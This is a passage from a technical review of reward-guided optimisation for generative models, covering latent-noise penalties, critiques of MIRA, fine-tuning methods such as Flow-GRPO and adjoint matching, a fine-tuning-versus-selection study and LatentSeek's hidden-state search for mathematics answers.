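In September 2025, Hwang and colleagues proposed a penalty that also examines the latent's frequencies. A Fourier transform rewrites the latent as a sum of waves, with ẑ_j the coefficient of wave j. A regular pattern concentrates its strength in a few waves, while Gaussian noise spreads it over all of them. The penalty has three parts:

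L₁ = |average of the z_i|
L₂ = |√(average of the z_i²) − 1|
L_power = average over groups of |(mean of |ẑ_j|/√d in the group) − 0.875|.

L₂ has nearly the same effect as ReNO's length penalty. L_power divides the waves into groups of 16 and controls only each group's average strength, because pushing each wave separately towards a target would make them all equally strong, which they are not in Gaussian noise. For a Gaussian draw, |ẑ_j|/√d averages about 0.886, which Hwang and colleagues approximate as 0.875. The total penalty, L₁ + L₂ + 25 L_power, is computed after a random shuffle.

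One test started from a checkerboard latent for FLUX and minimised each penalty with no reward. After 10,000 rounds, the length penalty had left a strong checkerboard. DNO's penalty left some visible structure, and the image had unnatural textures. The new penalty produced a noise-like latent and a clean picture of a guitar, in about a fiftieth of the time DNO's penalty took.

They also compared the penalties in the 500-round search for a higher aesthetic score described earlier, with ImageReward and HPSv2 as the held-out scores.

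| Penalty | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.99 | 0.83 | 0.296 |
| Search without penalty | 8.11 | 0.35 | 0.264 |
| Length, as in ReNO | 8.15 | 0.77 | 0.288 |
| Means and covariances, as in DNO | 8.08 | 0.64 | 0.283 |
| Moments and frequencies | 8.44 | 0.84 | 0.293 |

The length penalty alone prevented most of the damage and did better here than DNO's more elaborate test. The new penalty did best. With it, search raised the aesthetic score by nearly 2.5 points but left scores on the held-out rewards about the same as with no search.

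The results were more encouraging when PickScore was the reward. HPSv2 rose from 0.275 to 0.303 with the new penalty, compared with 0.288 without a penalty. Hwang and colleagues say their method is best on every metric, but DNO's penalty gave a slightly higher ImageReward in this test (0.61 against 0.59).

### What a test on one latent can miss

Both DNO's penalty and the newer one use random shuffles. Averaged over all shuffles, such a penalty depends only on which numbers a latent contains, not on their order. This is a serious gap because regular patterns in the order can damage an image.

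The Gaussian example shows how large the gap is. Let half of the 16,384 entries of u be 1/128 and the other half −1/128. Rearranging the numbers in an ordinary draw so that the larger half line up with the positive entries raises the reward from around 0 to about 102 but leaves the average penalty unchanged.

The next table shows the three penalties for this latent and four others, with blocks of two numbers for DNO's test. The first two numeric columns are in nats, and higher values mean a larger penalty.

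| Latent | Length | Means and covariances | Moments and frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary draw | near 0 | near 0 | 2.3 |
| All zeros | infinite | 650 | 22.9 |
| One number equal to 128, the rest zero | near 0 | 650 | 3.1 |
| Half +1 and half −1, in any order | near 0 | near 0 | 2.3 |
| Ordinary draw, rearranged | near 0 | near 0 | 2.3 |

DNO's test easily detects the latent with a single large number, but the newer penalty barely increases, because a single spike is equally strong at all frequencies. None of the penalties detects the latent made of +1s and −1s, which equals 128u if its signs match those of u.

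An ordinary draw scores 2.3 on the newer penalty rather than zero, because the group averages vary by chance. A search can get below 2.3 by making the frequencies more even than in real Gaussian noise. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a low value doesn't guarantee a Gaussian latent.

A shuffled penalty can remove a checkerboard, probably because each shuffle produces some chance irregularities, and correcting them changes the numbers in ways unrelated to the original pattern. Thousands of these corrections would erase it.

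A better test of the latent alone would not solve the whole problem, because it can't detect whether the reward favours the latent's direction. For nearly every direction u, the entries of 128u look like a Gaussian draw, and every ordinary draw is extreme along its own direction. A draw is suspicious only if the reward happens to favour that direction. Even then, the latent is normal input for the generator, so its output should look normal even if the reward overrates it.

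### Single latents and distributions

Zhai and colleagues argue in the MIRA paper that constraints on latents are fundamentally insufficient. They show that tiny changes to the starting noise can produce markedly different images for the same prompt, and conclude that the constraint has to apply to the images. In their paper on noise hypernetworks, Eyring and colleagues rely on the seemingly opposite claim that, by the data-processing inequality, a limit on the divergence of the latents also limits the divergence of the outputs.

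The claims are compatible because Zhai and colleagues compare two individual latents, while the inequality compares distributions. A small shift can change an individual output completely while barely changing the distribution of outputs. In the three-output generator from earlier, the latent 1.27 produces A and 1.29 produces B, so adding 0.02 to every latent would change the first output from A to B. But the shifted distribution would diverge from the original by only 0.0002 nats, and A's share of the outputs would fall only from 90.0% to 89.6%. A changed image also isn't necessarily worse.

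The formal proof in the MIRA paper is weaker than its pictures. It uses a simple random process, x_{t−1} = θx_t + ε_t, where ε_t is fresh noise with standard deviation σ and θ is above 1. Starting this process from z₁ or z₂ gives two distributions of outputs, whose divergence after T steps is

D_KL = [θ^(2T)(θ² − 1) / (2σ²(θ^(2T) − 1))] (z₁ − z₂)².

For any fixed θ, the divergence shrinks to zero as the two latents approach each other. With θ = 1.1, σ = 1 and many steps, the divergence is only about a tenth of the squared distance between them. This multiplier can grow without limit only if θ can. The proof therefore shows that no single distance is safe for all generators, but it doesn't show that closeness is meaningless for a particular generator.

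A general property of Gaussian distributions better supports Zhai and colleagues' concern. If a set of latents has a total probability of one in a million, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of all draws lie within a distance of 4.75 of it, in any number of dimensions. For SD-Turbo, this distance is less than 4% of a typical latent's length. If those latents produce garbled images that the reward overrates, a search may need to move only a short way to reach them. ReNO can move that far in a single round once its steps reach full size.

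The data-processing inequality doesn't protect against this, because it doesn't limit where a search can move a single latent. It applies to the distribution of final latents over many random starts, but none of the penalties described so far limits that distribution's divergence. For example, a search that moved every starting latent to 128u would satisfy the length penalty, but the resulting distribution would have infinite divergence. The inequality applies more directly to a hypernetwork, because the hypernetwork's penalty estimates the divergence of a whole distribution, though with the errors described earlier.

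### MIRA's penalty

MIRA is meant to maximise the reward minus β times the KL divergence between the distribution of images generated from the optimised latent z and the distribution generated from the starting latent z₀. This makes sense if z is only the starting noise and the sampler adds fresh noise later. In the experiments, however, Zhai and colleagues optimised the noise at every step, so each latent produces exactly one image, and the divergence is infinite whenever the two images differ.

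The algorithm actually uses a different penalty:

β(S₀ − S), with S = Σ σ_t² ‖s(x_t)‖².

Here s is the score, which is the gradient of the log-density at the noisy image x_t, and σ_t is the noise strength at step t. S is the sum over all the steps for the current latent. S₀ is the same sum for the starting latent, computed once before the search begins.

Because S₀ is a constant, it disappears from the gradient, so the penalty only pushes S upwards and doesn't pull the image back towards the original. An image completely different from the original incurs no penalty if it has the same S, and receives a bonus if its S is higher. Zhai and colleagues measured slightly negative values, which they attribute to sampling error. A KL divergence can never be negative, but a difference between two sums can be, even without sampling error.

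The derivation also undermines the idea that this is a constraint on images. It approximates the score by −(x_t − μ_t)/σ_t², where μ_t is the mean of the sampling step. The sampler itself sets x_t = μ_t + σ_t ξ_t, where ξ_t is the noise of that step. Substituting this gives

σ_t² ‖s(x_t)‖² = ‖ξ_t‖².

By this formula, S is the total squared length of the step noises, so the penalty rewards longer noise. If the score comes from the network's noise estimates instead, S is a weighted sum of their squared lengths. Neither version compares the new image with the old one.

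A sounder penalty is available from the same derivation. It starts from the fact that the divergence between whole sampling paths is at least as large as the divergence between the final images. If z is only the starting noise, the two sets of paths follow the same rules after the first step, so the path divergence is exactly

‖μ(z) − μ(z₀)‖² / (2σ²),

where μ and σ are the mean and noise strength of the first step. This takes little computation and is never negative, and it is zero only if the first step has the same mean for both latents. Zhai and colleagues leave the question of how closely their own approximation follows the true divergence to future work.

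MIRA-DPO adapts MIRA to rewards without gradients. It keeps two latents, generates an image from each and uses the reward only to decide which image wins. It then adjusts both latents to increase the winner's S₀ − S relative to the loser's. This pushes the winner's S down, the opposite of what MIRA's penalty does. In tests with a reward for small JPEG files, DNO's images of a blue pig and a yellow rabbit became nearly blank, while MIRA-DPO's kept their main features. These two examples provide little evidence about how reliable the method is, especially as the reward does not directly determine the direction of the search.

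### MIRA's results

MIRA's strongest result is a human study in which volunteers preferred its images to DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons. But MIRA had barely raised the aesthetic score, while DNO had raised it far beyond the generator's usual range. A fairer test would also have stopped DNO at MIRA's score. Zhai and colleagues note that early stopping improves the match with the prompt but lowers the reward, so it might have removed much of the difference. The study shows that people prefer a lightly optimised image to a heavily over-optimised one, but it doesn't show that MIRA's penalty is better than stopping early.

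MIRA's advantage over using the generator without search is also uncertain for this reward. GPT-4o chose MIRA's images over the generator's own for 27 of 45 prompts, which could be due to chance.

The brightness and darkness tests are more convincing because MIRA's rewards were not far below DNO's. GPT-4o preferred MIRA's images to DNO's in 78% of comparisons for brightness and 64% for darkness. Against plain images, MIRA won 91% of comparisons for brightness and 89% for darkness, while DNO won 76% and 67%. Some of this advantage may still come from optimising less, but MIRA achieved most of the change that the rewards were meant to produce.

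The penalty can evidently help even though it doesn't measure what Zhai and colleagues intended. In their measurements on animal prompts, S₀ − S grew steadily during DNO's search, so S was falling. A penalty that raises S opposes this change, which may simply tend to accompany damage to the image. Nothing guarantees that the same would hold for another reward or generator. Zhai and colleagues also chose different values of β for different rewards, from 0.2 for the aesthetic score to 1 for brightness. Higher values of β gave lower rewards and better matches with the prompt.

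In another test, DNO's aesthetic score rose with the number of sampling steps, while MIRA's stayed nearly flat. Zhai and colleagues take this as a sign that MIRA resists over-optimisation, but the score would also stay flat if the search barely moved from its starting point.

In two further human studies, both with HPSv2 as the reward, MIRA won 63.4% of comparisons with ReNO on SDXL-Turbo but only 55.8% of comparisons with DNO on SDXL. The studies used 50 prompts, so the second margin in particular might not hold with other prompts. The smaller advantage over DNO may be due to the reward as well as the generator. HPSv2 takes the prompt into account, so a search that optimises it gains less by losing the subject of the picture.

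## Fine-tuning the weights instead

A latent search must repeat its work and its safeguards for every image. Fine-tuning applies the reward during training, so that ordinary latents then produce better outputs. Here f_φ is a generator with adjustable weights φ, and p_φ is the distribution of its outputs. With a KL penalty, most fine-tuning methods target the reward-tilted distribution p*, as latent samplers do. The fine-tuning methods differ in what they require of the reward and the generator.

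### Training methods

Policy gradients need only reward values. They rest on an identity that Shin and colleagues quote:

∇_φ E[r(x)] = E[r(x) ∇_φ log p_φ(x)].

The right-hand side is an average over the generator's own outputs, so training can generate images, score them and make the high-scoring ones more probable. Computing p_φ(x) for a diffusion model is impractical because many sampling paths lead to the same image, so DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation) uses the probability of the whole path instead. Each step of a stochastic sampler draws the next state from a Gaussian with mean μ_φ(x_t) and standard deviation σ, so its log-density is −‖x_next − μ_φ(x_t)‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. The update moves each predicted mean towards the sampled next state if the finished image scores above average, and away from it if the image scores below average. Each image provides only one score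 for dozens of steps, each involving thousands of numbers, so the estimate is noisy and training takes many images.

Flow models usually have deterministic samplers, whose steps have no density. Flow-GRPO adds noise to each step during training and adjusts the velocity so that the distribution at each noise level stays the same. It generates a group of images for every prompt and compares each image's reward with the group's average. The added noise makes the steps Gaussian, so the KL penalty is easy to compute. It is the sum over steps of ‖μ_φ(x_t) − μ(x_t)‖²/(2σ²), averaged over paths, where μ_φ and μ are the step means of the fine-tuned and original generators and σ is the step's standard deviation. By the data-processing inequality, this is at least as large as the KL divergence between the two generators' distributions of finished images.

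DRaFT and AlignProp follow the reward's gradient back through the sampler, just as a latent search does, but they use it to update the weights:

∇_φ r(f_φ(z)) = (∂f_φ/∂φ)ᵀ ∇_x r(x).

The reward's gradient gives a far more precise direction than a policy gradient, but using it requires a differentiable reward and a lot of memory. Both methods can save memory by sending the gradient through only some of the sampling steps. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding from the DRaFT paper that some models lost diversity and developed visual patterns specific to the reward. It also cites other researchers' conjecture that direct access to the gradient makes over-optimisation more likely.

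Diffusion-DPO needs no reward model, only pairs of images in which people preferred one to the other. It starts by solving the formula for p* for the reward:

r(x) = α log(p*(x)/p(x)) + α log Z.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the unknown Z cancels. The probability that people prefer a to b becomes

σ(α log(p*(a)/p(a)) − α log(p*(b)/p(b))).

Training replaces p* with p_φ and maximises the probability of the recorded choices. Diffusion-DPO approximates each log-ratio by adding noise to the image and measuring how much better the new network estimates that noise than the original. The loss falls when the new network improves more on the preferred image than on the rejected one.

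Adjoint matching fine-tunes flow and diffusion models toward p*. With a stochastic sampler, reaching p* generally requires reweighting the starting noise as well as steering the later steps. Adjoint matching avoids the reweighting by injecting so much noise during training that the finished image is independent of the starting noise, so the starting distribution can stay Gaussian. Each round samples a path, computes the reward's gradient at the final image and carries it back through the original generator's steps. The network then learns by regression to add this gradient, suitably scaled, to its velocity at each step. As Venkatraman and colleagues point out, the method needs a differentiable reward and a flow that has an equivalent stochastic version. These requirements rule out FoldFlow 2, the protein generator in their experiments.

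### The missing density of a one-step generator

The penalty for Gaussian steps is no help with a one-step generator, which has no intermediate noise. If f is invertible and its output has as many numbers as its latent, the density of an output is

log p(x) = log N(z; 0, I) − log|det J|,

where J is the Jacobian of f at z. For SD-Turbo, J has 16,384 rows, and computing it exactly takes one backward pass per row. The determinant then takes over a trillion multiplications, for a single image. Nothing in the training of a one-step generator guarantees that it is invertible, either.

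For a GAN, the KL divergence may not be finite. Suppose a generator maps a single number z to the point (z, 0), and fine-tuning changes this to (z, 0.001). Each output moves by only 0.001, but the new outputs lie on a line that the old generator never reached, so the divergence is infinite. StyleGAN3 maps 512 latent numbers to 196,608 output numbers, so a small change to its weights could have the same effect. Latent samplers avoid this problem because they start from a Gaussian whose density is known.

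Shin and colleagues list several workarounds, including adding noise, estimating the density and training separate networks to learn it. They consider these computationally demanding, unstable or disruptive to the generator's usual sampling. When they applied Flow-GRPO to one-step generators, they added Gaussian noise to the output, which reduces the KL penalty to the easily computed ‖f_φ(z) − f(z)‖²/(2σ²). But training then relies on rewards for noisy outputs that the generator would not normally produce.

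### NPO against fine-tuning

Shin and colleagues compared NPO, their latent sampler, with Flow-GRPO and FAV-B. FAV-B generates a batch of outputs, uses random perturbations to estimate how each should change to raise the reward, and trains the generator to produce the changed versions. Neither Flow-GRPO nor FAV-B needs reward gradients. In the comparison, both trained small added matrices with about as many trainable parameters as NPO's network.

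Fine-tuning achieved little with one sampling step. On SD-Turbo, the aesthetic score started at 6.11 and finished at 6.11 with Flow-GRPO, 5.97 with FAV-B and 6.47 with NPO. The added noise may explain why Flow-GRPO made no progress. Hybrid-1, the gradient estimate that perturbs finished images, also did poorly on the aesthetic score.

With four steps, Flow-GRPO raised both rewards more than NPO did but damaged the images. The next table shows results for SANA-Sprint. The second reward favours small JPEG files, and diversity is the average perceptual distance between images for the same prompt.

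| Reward | Method | Result on that reward | ImageReward (held out) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | None | 6.18 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| | FAV-B | 6.22 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| | Flow-GRPO | 6.67 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| | NPO | 6.54 | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| Small files | None | full size | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| | FAV-B | 71% of full size | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| | Flow-GRPO | 22% | −2.00 | 0.11 |
| | NPO | 36% | 0.32 | 0.32 |

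On the aesthetic score, NPO achieved most of Flow-GRPO's gain with no loss in the held-out score. Keeping the weights frozen worked less well for file size. NPO halved the diversity and lost two-thirds of the ImageReward score, so it also over-optimised, though less than Flow-GRPO. FAV-B did little damage but reduced file size much less.

Collapse was most obvious in the text experiment. With a reward for passages about science, Flow-GRPO raised the average score from 0.13 to 0.59, but some of its samples eventually contained only full stops. NPO reached 0.94, and its text stayed about as varied as the original generator's.

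For proteins, the reward favoured β-sheets and a mixture of structures. Shin and colleagues also measured the designable share, as in ZeNO's protein experiment.

| Method | Log-reward | Designable share | Similarity between proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.86 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| FAV-B | −0.70 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

Flow-GRPO's designability fell to zero in all five training runs, with 32 backbones tested in each. NPO had a much higher reward and kept most of the designability on average, but its designability varied widely between runs. The mean was 0.30 and the standard deviation 0.29 over five runs, so at least one run must have fallen below 0.18. The proteins also became much more alike.

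These results are good evidence that policy gradients transfer badly to few-step generators when only reward values are available. They are weaker evidence about fine-tuning in general, because Flow-GRPO was designed for samplers with many steps. Shin and colleagues also adapted two newer fine-tuning methods, AWM and DiffusionNFT, which estimate likelihoods much as NPO does. Both reached aesthetic scores similar to NPO's but lost diversity.

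### Adjoint matching against a latent sampler

Fine-tuning did better in Venkatraman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, which used a many-step flow model and a differentiable reward. Adjoint matching, the fine-tuning method, reached an FID of 19.5, compared with 34.3 for their outsourced sampler, and a higher average reward (−3.09 against −3.35). It took about 12 hours to train on one A100, while the sampler took 5.

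Adjoint matching had an advantage over the sampler because it used the classifier's gradient. Both methods target the same tilted distribution, and the right latents would reproduce it exactly, so the gap probably comes from how well each method was trained rather than from a limit on what latents can achieve. Venkatraman and colleagues did not try adjoint matching on Stable Diffusion 3 because they considered it too computationally demanding to differentiate through the reward model, the decoder and the whole sampler.

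### Fine-tuning by Wasserstein gradient flow

A method from August 2026 fine-tunes one-step generators without computing any densities. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow*, limit each update by the Wasserstein distance. Its square, W₂², is the smallest average squared distance that outputs have to move to turn one distribution into another. In the example of the two lines, W₂ is just 0.001. Each update looks for the distribution ρ that minimises

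W₂²(ρ_old, ρ)/(2h) + D_KL(ρ ‖ target),

where h is the step size and the target is a reward-tilted distribution. In practice, training repeats four operations:

1. Generate outputs with an older copy of the generator and weight each by exp(βr), where β = 1/α.
2. Train a discriminator to tell these weighted outputs from those of the new generator.
3. Train the new generator to raise the discriminator's score, with a penalty of ‖f_φ(z) − f_old(z)‖²/(2h) for changing the output of each latent.
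4. After a set number of updates, replace the older copy with the new generator.

Training uses the reward only as a weight, so it doesn't need its gradient. But replacing the older copy changes the target. If every round reached its target exactly, the outputs after k rounds would follow a distribution proportional to p(x) exp(kβr(x)). The tilt toward high reward would keep growing until training ended. The paper's convergence theorem assumes a fixed target with a simple shape, so it doesn't cover this procedure.

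On CIFAR-10, with a reward for large JPEG files, β = 3 raised the average size from 1.29 to 1.42 kilobytes and FID from 3.9 to 9.3. With β = 20, the average size reached 1.62 kilobytes and FID reached 57.0. On ImageNet, the method raised all four rewards tested, while FID rose from 3.4 to between 28 and 60. Hwang, Han and colleagues argue that FID has to rise when the target is far from the original data. That is partly true, since a generator rewarded for red images should no longer match ordinary photographs, but it also means FID can't separate damage from the intended change. The aesthetic score, which training did not optimise, is more reassuring. It rose from 4.67 to 4.92 with the reward for large files and fell by at most 0.12 on the other three tasks.

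The method beat an adapted version of preference training on most of these rewards. Hwang, Han and colleagues did not test it on text-to-image generation, so there is no direct comparison with ReNO or NPO.

### Reward hacking in the weights

In January 2026, Hong and colleagues compared the effects of different rewards by using reinforcement learning to train Janus-Pro, which generates an image as a sequence of tokens. They trained it with HPS alone, an object detector alone, the two together, or a vision-language model that checks the image against the prompt. Each reward mostly improved scores of its own kind. Training on the detector raised the detector's score but lowered measures of visual appeal, and HPS did the reverse. HPS also produced oversaturated colours, while the detector and the vision-language model produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects.

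All four versions also produced malformed objects, such as duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why the rewards allowed this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had such flaws. HPS scored the flawless image higher in 53% of pairs, barely better than guessing, and the aesthetic predictor did so in only 42%. With ties counted as half, the figure was 68% for ImageReward and 58% for the detector. Because these errors come from the reward models, a latent search that uses the same models can't rely on them to reject malformed images either.

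Combining HPS with the detector helped only partly. Hong and colleagues then added a reward that targets the flaws directly. They used about 200 example images to refine an instruction that asks a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and took the probability of "no" as the reward. The reward was higher for the flawless image in 80% of pairs. On a benchmark scored by GPT-4o, adding this reward to HPS raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 for the one-billion-parameter Janus-Pro and from 0.47 to 0.66 for the seven-billion-parameter version.

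Training on HPS alone raised the smaller model's realism score from its original 0.36 to 0.45 but lowered the larger model's from 0.55 to 0.47. A flawed reward can still improve a weak generator, but it can also reduce the realism of one that starts out better.

### The exchange rate between fine-tuning and selection

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, November 2026) measures the benefit of fine-tuning as an exchange rate, the smallest n at which best-of-n selection from the base model is correct as often as one image from the fine-tuned model. The base model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the fine-tuned model was a public Flow-GRPO version trained with a reward from GenEval's object detector. This training had raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95.

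The test used 398 new prompts in GenEval's style, including 140 about objects that the training reward could not recognise. A vision-language model with 8 billion parameters picked the best of 16 base images by answering one yes-or-no question about each. An image counted as correct only if both a second vision-language model and an object detector accepted it. Bhatnagar fixed the main test before generating any test images.

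These judges rated a single base image correct for 41.2% of prompts and a single fine-tuned image correct for 68.0%. Best-of-16 reached 58.8%, 9.3 points below fine-tuning, and best-of-32 reached only 60.3%. At least one of the 16 images was correct for 75.6% of prompts, so the picker often chose an incorrect image when a correct one was available. With a perfect picker, which selects using the judges' verdicts, it took 7.5 base images to match one fine-tuned image.

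For the main result, best-of-16 was 9.6 points behind when scored by the detector alone and 2.0 points ahead when scored by the vision-language judge. Bhatnagar therefore had images judged by three people who had no part in designing the study and didn't know which model had made each image. They made 6,371 judgements over the whole study, including those in three checks that compared selected base images with fine-tuned ones. The next table shows how often the selected base image was correct minus how often a single fine-tuned image was, in percentage points.

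| Who picked the base image | All prompts | No position (319 prompts) | Position (79 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion model, from 16 | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| Same model, new images | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| 38-billion model, from 16 | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| Perfect picker, from 8 | −9.3 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| Perfect picker, from 32 | −4.8 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
| A person, from 8 | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

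The perfect picker is perfect only according to the automatic judges, so people could do better. On prompts that don't mention a position, best-of-16 was about as good as fine-tuning, and a person choosing among the images needed only about three to do as well. On prompts that ask for a position, such as one object to the left of another, people found a correct image among eight for 52% of prompts, while a single image from the fine-tuned model was correct for 92%. The overall gap therefore depends on the share of prompts that ask for a position. Based on the first two rows, selection and fine-tuning would tie if that share were about one in twenty.

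The human checks also explain why the judges disagreed. On the images from the first check, where people saw a gap of 5.5 points, the detector reported a gap of 10.8 and the vision-language judge reported a slight lead for selection. The detector accepted 90% of the correct fine-tuned images but only 79% of the correct selected ones. It resembles the reward used in training, so the fine-tuned model had learned to make images that such a detector recognises. The vision-language judge accepted 35% of the incorrect selected images but only 19% of the incorrect fine-tuned ones. Each selected image had been chosen because a similar model scored it highly, so its mistakes tended to be ones that such models overlook. Either judge alone would have given a misleading answer, so the many other comparisons of search and fine-tuning that rely on automatic scores may also mislead.

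Bhatnagar also found 20 prompts that only the fine-tuned model solved within 128 tries, and 3 that only the base model did. With 1,024 tries, the base model solved 10 of those 20. Most of the other 10 combined a position with unusual colours, as in "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza".

Simple tilting doesn't fully describe what fine-tuning did. If the reward is 1 for a correct image and 0 otherwise, tilting multiplies the odds of a correct image by the same factor, e^(1/α), for every prompt. Fine-tuning raised the odds about sixfold on average, but the increase varied far more between prompts than chance would explain. Applying the average increase to every prompt predicts an accuracy of 61.5%, well below the actual 68.0%.

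Most of the change happened early in sampling. On 33 prompts with large gains, Bhatnagar used the fine-tuned model for the first 8 of 40 steps and the base model for the rest. This kept 89% of the gain, while the reverse order kept 30%. The result fits the large advantage on positions, because the early steps set the layout. It also suggests that methods like DRaFT would do little for layout if they sent the gradient through only the last few steps.

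The study tests selection, not gradient search. Bhatnagar also tried two simple searches that used as much compute as best-of-16. One previewed 32 candidates early, and the other searched near the best noise found so far. Each gained only 1.8 points. A gradient search might do better, but ReNO improved positions only slightly, so there is little reason to expect a gradient search to close the gap. More draws and a more accurate picker could help more. In the earlier test with 3,200 draws and GenEval's detector as the reward, selection solved 84% and 90% of simple position prompts on two one-step generators.

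### Cost, access and reach

Fine-tuning pays for itself only if people use the model enough. One image took 1.75 seconds on an A100 with either version of the model, while best-of-16 took 28.7 seconds. Each 1,000 GPU-hours of training therefore pays for itself after

3,600,000 / (28.7 − 1.75) ≈ 134,000 prompts.

The owner of Flow-GRPO's code estimates that training this model took about 2,000 GPU-hours, which doubles the break-even point to 267,000 prompts. A newer method reached the same GenEval score in about 90 hours on faster H100 cards, and by Bhatnagar's estimate that method would break even after about 36,000 prompts. These figures ignore differences in quality, so fine-tuning would be worth the compute much sooner on position prompts.

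Like fine-tuning, a latent sampler takes compute up front for training and then adds little per image. NPO adds about 0.09 seconds per image on SD-Turbo, or about 25 GPU-hours for a million images. Searching from scratch for every image takes the most compute at scale, but it can use a new reward immediately, while fine-tuning and latent samplers both need new training.

The gains from fine-tuning can carry over to new prompts. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 67% to 93% on Bhatnagar's prompts about objects that the training reward couldn't recognise. However, these prompts used the same sentence patterns as the training prompts, so the result doesn't show that the gains extend to freely written prompts.

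The methods also need different kinds of access. Fine-tuning requires the generator's weights. A gradient search needs them too, because it differentiates through the network, but it doesn't have to change them. ZeNO, NPO and outsourced sampling require only control over the latent and access to the output. Best-of-n requires only the outputs, so it works with a model available only through a company's online interface.

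Fine-tuning can be easy to undo. Flow-GRPO stored its changes in small added matrices, and removing them restores the original model, just as removing a latent sampler does.

Changing the weights can also extend the generator's range, although a method that reached p* exactly would not. The ten prompts that Bhatnagar's base model never solved may be examples of this, but 1,024 failures aren't enough to tell whether an image is impossible or just very rare. The difference hardly matters in practice, since few people would generate thousands of images to get one that is correct.

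### Using both

Search can start from a fine-tuned generator. Guimarães and Perona applied their method, Progressive Seed Pruning, which drops weak candidates early, to models that others had trained with Diffusion-DPO on the choices collected for PickScore. The table gives GenEval scores, and best-of-4 and pruning use the same number of denoising steps.

| Generator | Sampling | Original weights | Fine-tuned weights |
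|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | One image | 0.434 | 0.454 |
| | Best-of-4 | 0.542 | 0.562 |
| | Pruning | 0.574 | 0.593 |
| SDXL | One image | 0.529 | 0.581 |
| | Best-of-4 | 0.629 | 0.657 |
| | Pruning | 0.645 | 0.667 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the two gains add up, since fine-tuning raises the score by about 0.02 with or without pruning. On SDXL, fine-tuning raises it by 0.05 for a single image but only 0.02 with pruning, so the gains partly overlap. Pruning with the original weights beat a single image from the fine-tuned model on both models, but it used four times as many denoising steps. The fine-tuning also targeted general preference rather than the object counts and positions that GenEval checks, so a model trained for those would have been a stronger baseline.

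Selection also improved Bhatnagar's fine-tuned alternative, a Flow-GRPO model. Best-of-16 raised its accuracy, as scored by the two automatic judges, from 68.0% to 77.8%, a gain of 9.8 points compared with 17.5 for the base model. The gain may be smaller partly because fine-tuning made the images for each prompt more alike, leaving less to choose from. By one measure of variety, 32 images from the base model were equivalent to 4.3 clearly different ones, compared with 3.1 for the fine-tuned model.

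## Language models, whose latents have no known prior

Most language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, rather than starting from Gaussian noise. At each position, the network computes a vector, called the hidden state, from the prompt and the text so far. A final layer, called the head, turns this vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model then draws one token according to these probabilities, which is the only random step.

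In principle, the random draws used to sample tokens could serve as a latent. At each position, the sampler would divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths are the tokens' probabilities, draw a uniform random number from the interval, and pick the token whose segment contains it. A text of 500 tokens would then depend on 500 uniform random numbers, and the tilting identity would hold. But this latent is hard to search. Most small changes leave the text the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A change that replaces an early token can also alter everything after it.

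Researchers therefore usually optimise vectors inside the network, such as hidden states or the embeddings of input tokens. The model computes these vectors from the text instead of drawing them from a known distribution. The tilted latent distribution q* needs a known density to reweight, and these vectors have none. The tests for staying typical also fail, because without a known density no rule gives the normal length of a hidden state. One could assume a Gaussian around the starting vector, but tilting it would give a distribution that the model never uses.

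Language models allow a different check, because they give the exact probability of any finished text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is higher for text the model considers less likely. A sharp rise would suggest that a search has left the model's ordinary range. Endless repetition is easy to predict and has low perplexity, so it is useful to also measure the entropy of the tokens, which falls when a text repeats itself.

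### LatentSeek

LatentSeek, from Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Seek in the Dark*, changes hidden states to find better answers to mathematics problems. It treats each problem separately:

1. The model writes an ordinary answer, reasoning step by step. LatentSeek saves the hidden state behind each token.
2. It keeps the hidden states of the first part of the answer, usually 5% to 20%, as the latents z₁, …, z_N.
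3. The same model scores the answer between −1 and 0. Four prompts ask it to check the final answer, the understanding of the problem, the arithmetic and the completeness. If the score passes a threshold, the search stops.
4. Otherwise, each latent takes a policy-gradient step, z_t ← z_t + ηR ∇log π(x_t | z_t), where x_t is the token that z_t produced and R is the score.
5. The head turns the new latents into tokens, the model continues the text in the ordinary way, and the search returns to step 3. It makes at most ten updates.

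If the head has a weight vector w_v for each token v, the gradient in step 4 is

∇log π(x_t | z_t) = w_{x_t} − Σ_v π(v | z_t) w_v.

The reward R is never positive, so each update makes the current tokens less likely. This moves the search away from a rejected answer but doesn't indicate what would be better. Li and colleagues avoid positive rewards because the method always picks the most likely token, so a positive reward would only reinforce the current choice.

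Step 4 also treats the latents as independent. In ordinary generation, each hidden state depends on all the earlier tokens, but in LatentSeek a change to the third token has no effect on the fourth latent. Li and colleagues argue that the optimisation would otherwise concentrate on the first latent, since all the later tokens depend on it. They also compare the latents to the provers in a theorem about interactive proofs. The theorem says that a verifier with limited computing power can check very hard problems by questioning several powerful provers who can't communicate. The rest of the text and the reward correspond to the verifier. They present the analogy only as a heuristic, because it ignores how the gradient updates work. The theorem shows what suitable tokens and a suitable verifier could achieve, but it doesn't show that LatentSeek would find them.

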